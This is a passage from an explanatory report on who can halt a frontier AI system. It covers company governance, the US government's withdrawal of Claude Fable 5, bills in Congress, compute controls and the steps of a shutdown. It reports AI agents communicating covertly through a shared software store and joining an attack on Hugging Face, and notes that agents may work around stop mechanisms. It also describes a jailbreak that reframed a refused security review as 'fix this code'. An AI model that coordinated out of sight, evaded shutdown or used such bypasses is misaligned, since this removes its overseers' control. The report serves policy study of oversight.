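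Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or nonprofit above it. Its founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The February 2025 edition of its safety framework had internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, approve the response when a model approached a dangerous capability. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the next edition as covering more risks and assessing them more precisely. Even with better assessment, the councils are not independent, because they are part of the company whose product they judge. The management and board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have the final say, and Alphabet's founders have long held a majority of shareholder votes.

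| Company | Who could stop a release that the chief executive wants | Who could undo that decision | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's safety committee | The nonprofit's board, by changing the committee's powers | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members the trust elects | The board, or new directors chosen by the trust and other shareholders | None |
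| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management or board | The same people | None |

A formal committee may also leave nobody responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers and 75% for its rules on when to stop, but zero for naming a person responsible for each major risk.

### A named owner and a tested stop

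Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal in *Who Can Say No?* addresses that gap. They want each company to say publicly who can stop a model from being trained, released or run internally. A proper answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company must also have used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or else admit that it has done neither.

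Before acting on any important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who argued against the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The company would add the outcome later. The pay and promotion of the person who argues against a decision must not depend on its being approved. If the owner of the decision overrides a warning, the record would show the owner's name and written reason, while the objector's name would stay confidential.

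The record has to cover earlier decisions as well as the release itself. By the time a model is ready to sell, decisions about its training and about which incidents to dismiss as minor may have made the release hard to refuse. Under this scheme, for example, somebody would have been responsible for OpenAI's decision on 27 June not to stop its hacking evaluation, and would have written down why continuing was safe.

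A named owner may become too cautious, because people remember a disaster better than a benefit that never arrived. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging the owner on whether they considered the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than on how the decision turned out. This standard is fair, but it will be hard to apply after a serious accident.

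Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask a company only to publish names and procedures, which is a small burden. Later, a person who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop a short list of actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Outside supervisors would hold this power by contract and eventually by law. Three of the four authors disclose that they build tools for reviewing decisions. The authors also acknowledge that no theory proves their measures would work.

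OpenAI's committee partly meets that standard. It has a named chair and has used its power, but OpenAI has not published when or why, and nobody is known to have tested whether the committee could stop a running system. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page calls a way to "track and stop AI workloads". Such a tool makes it technically easier to stop a system, but OpenAI still has to say who may use it against management's wishes.

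### Pauses that any engineer can start

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a faster procedure for a scenario in which the US government has taken over AGI development and put it into one project. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once.

An engineer who wanted a halt would need to contact only one person, who would carry it out without first judging whether it was justified. Senior staff would take turns in this role. While on duty, they would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. After the halt, the engineer would have about an hour to send a justification to the compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would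 need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

Aviation and manufacturing already use this principle. Airlines train junior crew to speak up, because accidents often follow when they don't, and any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee might abuse the power to sabotage the project. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage. The alternative is to let staff request a pause and have the risk team answer quickly, but this would be too slow if a system could become uncontrollable within minutes.

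Leaders could also order a pause, since they might be the first to learn of a danger that engineers cannot see, such as a foreign government threatening to attack the project. The President could order an immediate halt through the same contact person, because the computers would be disconnected from outside networks and nobody could switch them off remotely.

Restarting would be harder. The technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The board would also require a safety case before and after pretraining, before any internal use, and whenever the project gave a model new permissions. A supermajority would have to approve each step. If five members each erred independently 10% of the time, a rule requiring four votes would approve about one dangerous step in 2,000 and block 8% of safe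 ones. A simple majority would approve slightly under 1% of dangerous steps and block the same share of safe ones. The extra delays are worth accepting when a mistake could be irreversible.

OpenAI has moved towards the same idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that long pauses are likely if a project takes the requirement seriously.

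A private company could adopt most of this design now, including the contact person and the one-hour rule, but the board would be harder to copy. In the government project, Congress would give the board its authority, the members would be experts in catastrophic risk with no product to sell, and no domestic rival would gain from a pause. A company can come closest by giving a committee a contractual right to refuse a restart and its own staff to run tests, and by paying its members a fixed fee instead of shares. Employees could then stop the system quickly, but management could not restart it without the committee's agreement.

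### Money on both sides of the decision

The unilateralist's curse would exist even if everyone were selfless, and in real companies most of the people who might say no also have money at stake, because executives and employees own shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, many employees were expecting to sell some of theirs. OpenAI is reportedly planning a public listing in 2027 or sooner, and Anthropic has already filed for one. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to release its best product and a strong reason not to announce that it must switch that product off.

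OpenAI's nonprofit faces this pressure too. Not For Private Gain puts its stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If withholding an AGI cut the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit would have about $10 billion less for charity, and a well-meaning director could persuade themselves that the mission favoured release. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is useful in court, but nobody can observe a director's motives. A written record of the evidence and objections would at least let others check whether the stated reasons made sense. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would continue if the company went public.

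A decision to withhold deserves as much suspicion as a decision to release. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is, which was Altman's complaint about Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Using a model internally can also be more profitable than selling it, and a committee that watched only for commercial pressure to release would miss that motive. Before accepting that a system is too dangerous for the public, the committee should ask which employees are still using it, for what, and why the danger does not apply to them.

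## When governments should decide

Most people inside a company who could refuse to launch an AGI would lose money by refusing. Government officials usually would not lose money, and they can bind every developer in the country at once. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. This is the clearest test so far of what happens when officials want to stop an AI system that its developer wants to keep selling.

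### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of its plans several times and officials had not objected. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

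Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not describe. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

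Officials apparently intended this. When Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, Lutnick answered, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its foreign staff and to an approved list of organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

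### Did the bypass matter?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner both sides trusted had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He said the administration then issued the order reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

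Anthropic replied that the bypass was trivial. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and Mowshowitz quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues. When they asked it to "fix this code", it did, and they then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris said defenders need every AI model to help them in exactly this way.

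Anthropic also gave the tasks to Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

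These comparisons show that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5, but they do not rule out that a determined attacker could have done so the same way. Mowshowitz illustrates the government's case with a bear that leaves its cage and eats only two flowers, where the worrying fact is that it got out. He rejects the analogy here and suggests an experiment to settle the question. One person would use the bypass on Fable 5 to attack real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, while others would try with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the person using Fable 5 did no better, the bypass would be harmless.

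Anthropic's published comparison used only the easy flaws from Amazon's report, so it doesn't answer that question. But the government was recalling a product on sale to the public, and it disclosed no evidence that the bypass gave attackers anything new. Based on the public record, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument.

Anthropic's own warnings had also made its reassurances easy to disbelieve. Officials had spent two months hearing from the company how dangerous this class of model was. A model can be uniquely dangerous even if a jailbreak of it reveals nothing unusual, because a narrow bypass can expose a small, harmless part of its abilities. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects, in *Who pulls the plug* (2026), that a company cannot make both claims. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the officials' complaint was nonsense, believed Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while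 it argued.

### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when they asked it to limit the release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. It had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for every customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including those who defend computer networks.

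The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

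A source told Mills that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had seen Anthropic lose its best product two weeks earlier.

The delay also shows that a check before release can miss the risks of a developer's internal use of a model. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had been keeping from most customers. Officials approved customers one by one, but that did not restrict the copies inside OpenAI.

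### Law, evidence and appeal

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two export powers the Commerce Department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

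Both were a poor fit. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. And a rule about named countries is an odd basis for requiring a licence for every foreigner.

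No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with programmers in Canada, sued as a customer but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. Anthropic did not sue. Mowshowitz thought that it would probably win but that suing would end any chance of a political settlement, which makes the right of appeal hard for a company in that position to use.

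An export order also does not require a developer to shut a model down. The order took Fable 5 offline only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest. The company kept the weights, and the order did not stop its American employees from running the model. A developer that used an AGI only internally, with American staff, could comply fully and keep running it.

The evidence was also thin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but could not establish why. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later found that this suspicion came from confusion with an incident weeks earlier. By Anthropic's account,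 the government's own researchers at CAISI eventually tested both the old safeguards, which had supposedly failed, and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The order's one clear success was its speed. The models went offline about a day after Amazon's call, far faster than any court or legislature could have acted. If Fable 5 had been helping someone attack hospitals, acting that quickly would have mattered a great deal.

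Restoration took 18 days, and nobody outside the negotiations knew what Anthropic had to do to end the ban. Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if he brings them back.

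Two Republican and two Democratic House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoration and by what criteria. Any law on emergency stops should settle these questions in advance. It could let officials stop a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, two weeks unless they gave a judge written evidence, in secret if necessary. It could also require them to tell the developer what it must show to restart. Under such a law, the government could have acted just as quickly in June, and Anthropic would have known by Saturday morning what it had to fix.

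### Powers that already exist

The main American policy on releases is *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days to set this up, so the process did not exist when officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour the order.

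Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that the section does not create a licensing requirement, though the White House official who spoke to Mills took it to mean that the order bars one. Another section leaves every agency's existing powers intact, including the export powers that Lutnick used.

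The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short. The order leaves another gap for AGI because it concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking.

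On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find a danger that the company missed, but the commitments are voluntary, so officials cannot use them to stop a developer that wants to continue. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but give nobody the power to halt a system. Of the forty AI governance instruments it surveys, only seven have binding requirements on stopping.

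The European Union has clearer authority. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act provides much of what the Fable order lacked, because it names the authority and the penalty, and companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. But while the Commission could keep an American AGI off the European market, it couldn't switch off the copies in Texas, and the Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal work.

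### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Four are most relevant here, and none had become law by early December.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft and became a separate bill within seven weeks, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The July version based developers' duties, including independent audits and incident reports, on their size and aimed to set uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, has since revised it. According to a 4 December comparison in the newsletter Transformer, the revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the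 Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force.

The AI Kill Switch Act appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | On what grounds | Main difference |
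|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The same | The developer lacks approval, or the model is dangerous | Approval needed before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The same | The model is dangerous, or capabilities are growing faster than the regulator allows | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions |
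| AI Kill Switch Act | The federal government | The model is risky | Covers shutting a model down as well as restricting it |

The bills differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose ten advanced models are ready for release and the regulator has time to test eight. The MONITOR Act would keep the two untested models off the market, while the FRONTIER Act would let them go on sale because the regulator has no finding against them. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better for ordinary software, since most products are harmless and delay is expensive, but the MONITOR Act's rule is better for an AGI because it may be impossible to recall after a mistake.

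But approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Of the four, the SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into the company's internal work, because its evaluators would see models that nobody plans to sell. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though, and OpenAI replaced Astra in less than eleven weeks. The AI Kill Switch Act would address a running system most directly, but "risky" is a very broad ground for action. Unless Congress defined the word tightly, officials could use the new law to repeat the Fable order on the same evidence.

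### Amodei's law and the charge of capture

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The government's power to block training is the most important difference from a rule about releases, because it would apply before a dangerous system existed.

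Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same accusation against Anthropic before. Capture means that a regulated industry bends the rules to its own advantage, usually by supporting requirements that a rich company can afford and a newcomer cannot. Testing and audits take a larger share of a small company's income, so Congress should take the charge seriously. One answer is to give smaller developers lighter duties, as the FRONTIER Act does.

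The charge is much weaker against the waiting period. A company loses most by waiting when its new model is a large improvement, so the rule would most hurt whichever company is furthest ahead, which Anthropic hopes to be.

Companies can also capture informal rules more easily than written ones. Amazon sells its own AI models, and its call to Washington led to the removal of a rival product. Amazon may have acted responsibly, and one source told Politico that the government had asked for its opinion. But nobody outside could check, because there were no rules on who could complain or what proof they needed. Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls approval without standards a beauty contest, in which companies compete to please the regulator. Sacks defended the Fable order, which left far more to officials' discretion than Amodei's law would.

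### Arguments for and against public control

The best argument for public control is that everyone bears the risk of an AGI, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Governments also have intelligence about foreign attackers that companies lack. A law that covers every developer removes the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway, and it avoids the antitrust problem that companies face when they agree to slow down.

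Letting a government decide also reduces the unilateralist's curse. The six developers in the earlier example together had a 47% chance of releasing a dangerous system. If a regulator could veto any release, made one judgement about all six systems, and was wrong 10% of the time, that chance would fall to 47% × 10%, or about 5%. This assumes that the regulator doesn't rely on the developers' tests. However, when the regulator wrongly objects to a safe system, which it might also do 10% of the time, nobody in the country gets that system.

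Critics doubt that governments know enough. The experts at CAISI impressed Altman, so the US government has technical skill, but the people making the decision in June may not have used it. Mowshowitz thinks the message was garbled between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the Treasury Secretary, neither of whom is a security researcher. His account relies partly on an anonymous source, and the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only broader concerns. A law could reduce the danger by requiring technical staff to write an assessment before the government issues an order, or within a day or two of the order in an emergency.

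Officials may also punish companies they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked the measure, finding that it appeared designed to punish the company, according to Mishcon de Reya. White House officials said that dispute had nothing to do with Fable 5, and their request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that they were worried about the technology and not just about Anthropic. But one official told Axios "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the matter and leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A company's attitude is no basis for deciding whether its model is dangerous. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most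 powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who complained of an informal licensing system "with no consistent rules".

The most serious worry is that a government might want the AGI for itself. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. When Lutnick partly lifted the ban on 26 June, federal agencies were among the first to regain Mythos 5, while the public still had no access to Fable 5. The government had a good reason for this, since many of the approved organisations defend critical infrastructure. But a government that kept an AGI from the public and used it for surveillance or war would concentrate power far more than a company could, because a government also has an army and police.

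A government with authority over an AGI could also decide to use it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on the company's model than Anthropic did. If Anthropic switched off an AGI that the military relied on, officials might try to have it switched back on. Any law that gives the government power to stop an AGI should therefore also limit how the government may use one, and give courts and legislators enough information to enforce that limit.

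Public control is still better than leaving the decision to the developer, if the law separates the power to stop an AGI from the power to use it. The Fable order is a poor argument against such a law because no such law was in place at the time. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

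### People in other countries

The Fable order applied to people who had no vote in the matter. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. An American official called exempting any country "completely illogical", according to a press report that Mowshowitz quotes. The order was meant to make the model safer, but it also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and had some of the people best able to judge whether the model was safer.

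Politicians abroad concluded that they needed their own AI. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said other people can unplug infrastructure they control. An abrupt American order can make a later international slowdown harder, because if more countries respond by building frontier models, no single government will be able to stop them all.

The opposite case would be worse for foreigners. If the United States allowed the launch of an AGI that other governments thought might kill everyone, about 96% of the people at risk would live in other countries. The EU could ban the product from its market but would still be exposed to the danger. Haggstrom demands the consent of most of the world's population, but no institution exists to obtain it. A more modest step would be to let a few foreign institutes test the system and to publish their objections before the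 launch. The institutes would have no veto, but the government allowing the launch would have to answer their objections in public.

### China

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules, in force since August 2023, cover political content as well as safety. They let Chinese officials stop a release more easily than American officials can, but they exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, which leaves the same gap for an AGI used only internally.

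China may be moving towards broader controls. On 3 November, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

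China has not offered to stop training frontier models, and an essay does not commit it to doing so. But these statements weaken Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause". If the Party's own theorists fear losing control of AI, American negotiators have something to discuss with them. Neither side would have to trust the other if each could check what the other was doing, and that depends on how easily inspectors can find the computers.

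### How governments could lose the choice

Governments may not always be able to stop AI development, even if they all want to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. Barnett belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The argument doesn't require the reader to share that view, because it concerns only whether governments could act if they came to hold it.

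Barnett wants governments to remain able to ban training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce a ban, they would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and inspect each other's compliance. This is feasible today because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, and only a few factories make them.

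A dangerous model is much harder to contain once it exists, because a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a developer that deleted its AGI could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett concludes that governments should stop anyone from training dangerous systems in the first place.

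Better algorithms will make even that harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is *a*, the time until a model that now takes 100,000 chips could be trained on 100 is:

log(1,000) / log(*a*)

This gives about six years if *a* is 3, three years if it is 10, and 20 months if it is 60. These figures assume that the training run takes equally long and the chips don't improve. Better chips would shorten the time. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips from its power supply alone, but they would struggle to find every room with 100 chips.

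Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, along with the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Political obstacles such as company lobbying are easier to reverse. Public dependence on AI falls in between, and the Fable case suggests that it develops quickly. The model had been on sale for three days when it went offline, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had already been using it.

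Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, as Barnett admits. That is a reason to act early, but it could also justify almost any restriction at almost any time. Barnett's immediate proposals are more limited than a ban: count existing AI chips, build location tracking into new ones, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to tell training from ordinary use, make companies report their models' capabilities, and start exchanging information with China. These measures would cause little disruption compared with a halt. But they would also give governments a detailed view of who was computing what, which a government could misuse to punish a disfavoured company. They therefore need the same legal limits as the power to stop a model.

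Barnett's argument implies that developers should involve the government earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both showed officials their models shortly before release, when the weights already existed and the only question left was who could use them. A developer that expects its next training run to produce an AGI should tell the government before the run begins, while officials can still stop the system from being built and other countries can still verify that they stopped it.

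## Switching the system off, storing it and turning it back on

An AGI in full use could be running as thousands of copies in several companies' data centres, with passwords to other people's systems and many jobs half finished. If its developer or a government decides to stop it, engineers need to know what to switch off, in what order, and what to do with the system afterwards. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the phrase "kill switch" leaves out most of this work. A switch is useless without people who have the authority, the evidence and the willingness to use it.

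### From escalators to AI agents

Perez compares four kinds of stop by asking what people can physically halt in each case, who is allowed to halt it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator is the simplest case of an emergency shutdown, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe. People still fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

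Suddenly stopping a chemical plant can cause a leak or explosion, so trained staff shut it down in a fixed order. They also have to read the warnings correctly. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff blamed the alarms on a familiar fault, and a gas leak killed four workers.

Stopping a train endangers the one behind it. Under an 1898 London rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. The next driver to set one off had to stop and treat silence afterwards as a danger signal, so the default was to stop if communication broke down.

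An AI agent can present all of these difficulties together. Someone has to notice the danger and act, a sudden halt may do damage, and the stop has to reach several places at once. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, the agent may also understand the stop mechanism and work around it. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene, and none of them is enough alone.

| Where someone can intervene | What can continue afterwards | Who usually controls it |
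|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's developer |
| The agent's access to tools | The agent's program, which may retry or use another tool | The company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The same program, if someone starts it elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with requests already sent | The model's developer |
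| The chips | Copies on other chips | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Effects outside the data centre | The utility or the data centre |

A developer that has never released its AGI can shut it down more easily, because it owns most of these places or rents them under contract. Once thousands of customers have connected the model to their own programs, no single company can stop everything.

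### The shutdown in order

None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined gives the order of steps for stopping an AI system. Engineers with several hours could work through seven steps.

They would start by listing every running copy, what it is doing, and which accounts and tools it may use. The list has to include copies at cloud partners and versions trained further for particular jobs. It still may not show how agents are working together. In OpenAI's July incident, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A list of running programs would not have shown that the agents were communicating through a shared store of software components.

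Next, the engineers move essential users to a substitute. This fails if no substitute exists, or if the substitute has a hidden dependence on the same model. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent would not restart the plants, which would need days to recover. Perez therefore wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as treating the most urgent patients or authorising payments.

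The engineers then stop new tasks by closing the queue and cancelling scheduled jobs. If one route is closed, an agent's program may try another, and other agents may keep handing it work, so the block has to cover every route on the list.

Ending tasks under way takes more care. If a program stops after taking money from one account but before paying it into another, somebody has to trace the money. Staff should let such steps finish or reverse them before they stop the copy. But a misaligned system could use the extra minutes to do harm, so people or ordinary software should do this cleanup where they can. Companies can prepare by delaying irreversible actions. If a bank holds an agent's transfers for an hour before settling them, staff who stop the agent half an hour after a harmful transfer can still cancel it.

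Once the tasks have ended, the engineers revoke the credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent use accounts and services. This works even if the model keeps trying to act, because the model only produces requests. To send an email, for example, it needs an ordinary program with access to the email account to carry out its request. Revocation fails if the agent has created or stolen keys that nobody knows about, or if another company controls the account.

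The system also needs a way to tell who is authorized to give it orders. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Equipment separate from the agent should check who is giving a command and enforce the command. Attackers can target that equipment too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software written to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because the software had accidentally shut the plant down.

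The sixth step is to confirm that nothing is still running. Engineers can compare their list with evidence the AGI cannot alter, such as electricity meters, cloud bills and network traffic recorded by separate equipment. These checks can show that the known machines are idle, but they cannot rule out a copy on an unknown one. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must notify each other and the authorities when they suspend or correct a risky system, but nobody has to confirm that it has stopped.

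Finally, the engineers secure the weights and the records. A railway disaster shows why this step is needed. In July 2013 a train engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and set too few hand brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A suspended AGI also needs safeguards that keep it stopped. Data-centre software often restarts programs that have stopped, so engineers have to disable that function, take the weights off connected machines and limit who can load them. They also need to store copies of the activity logs where the AGI cannot reach them, and to do this before cutting the power, because a power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators will need.

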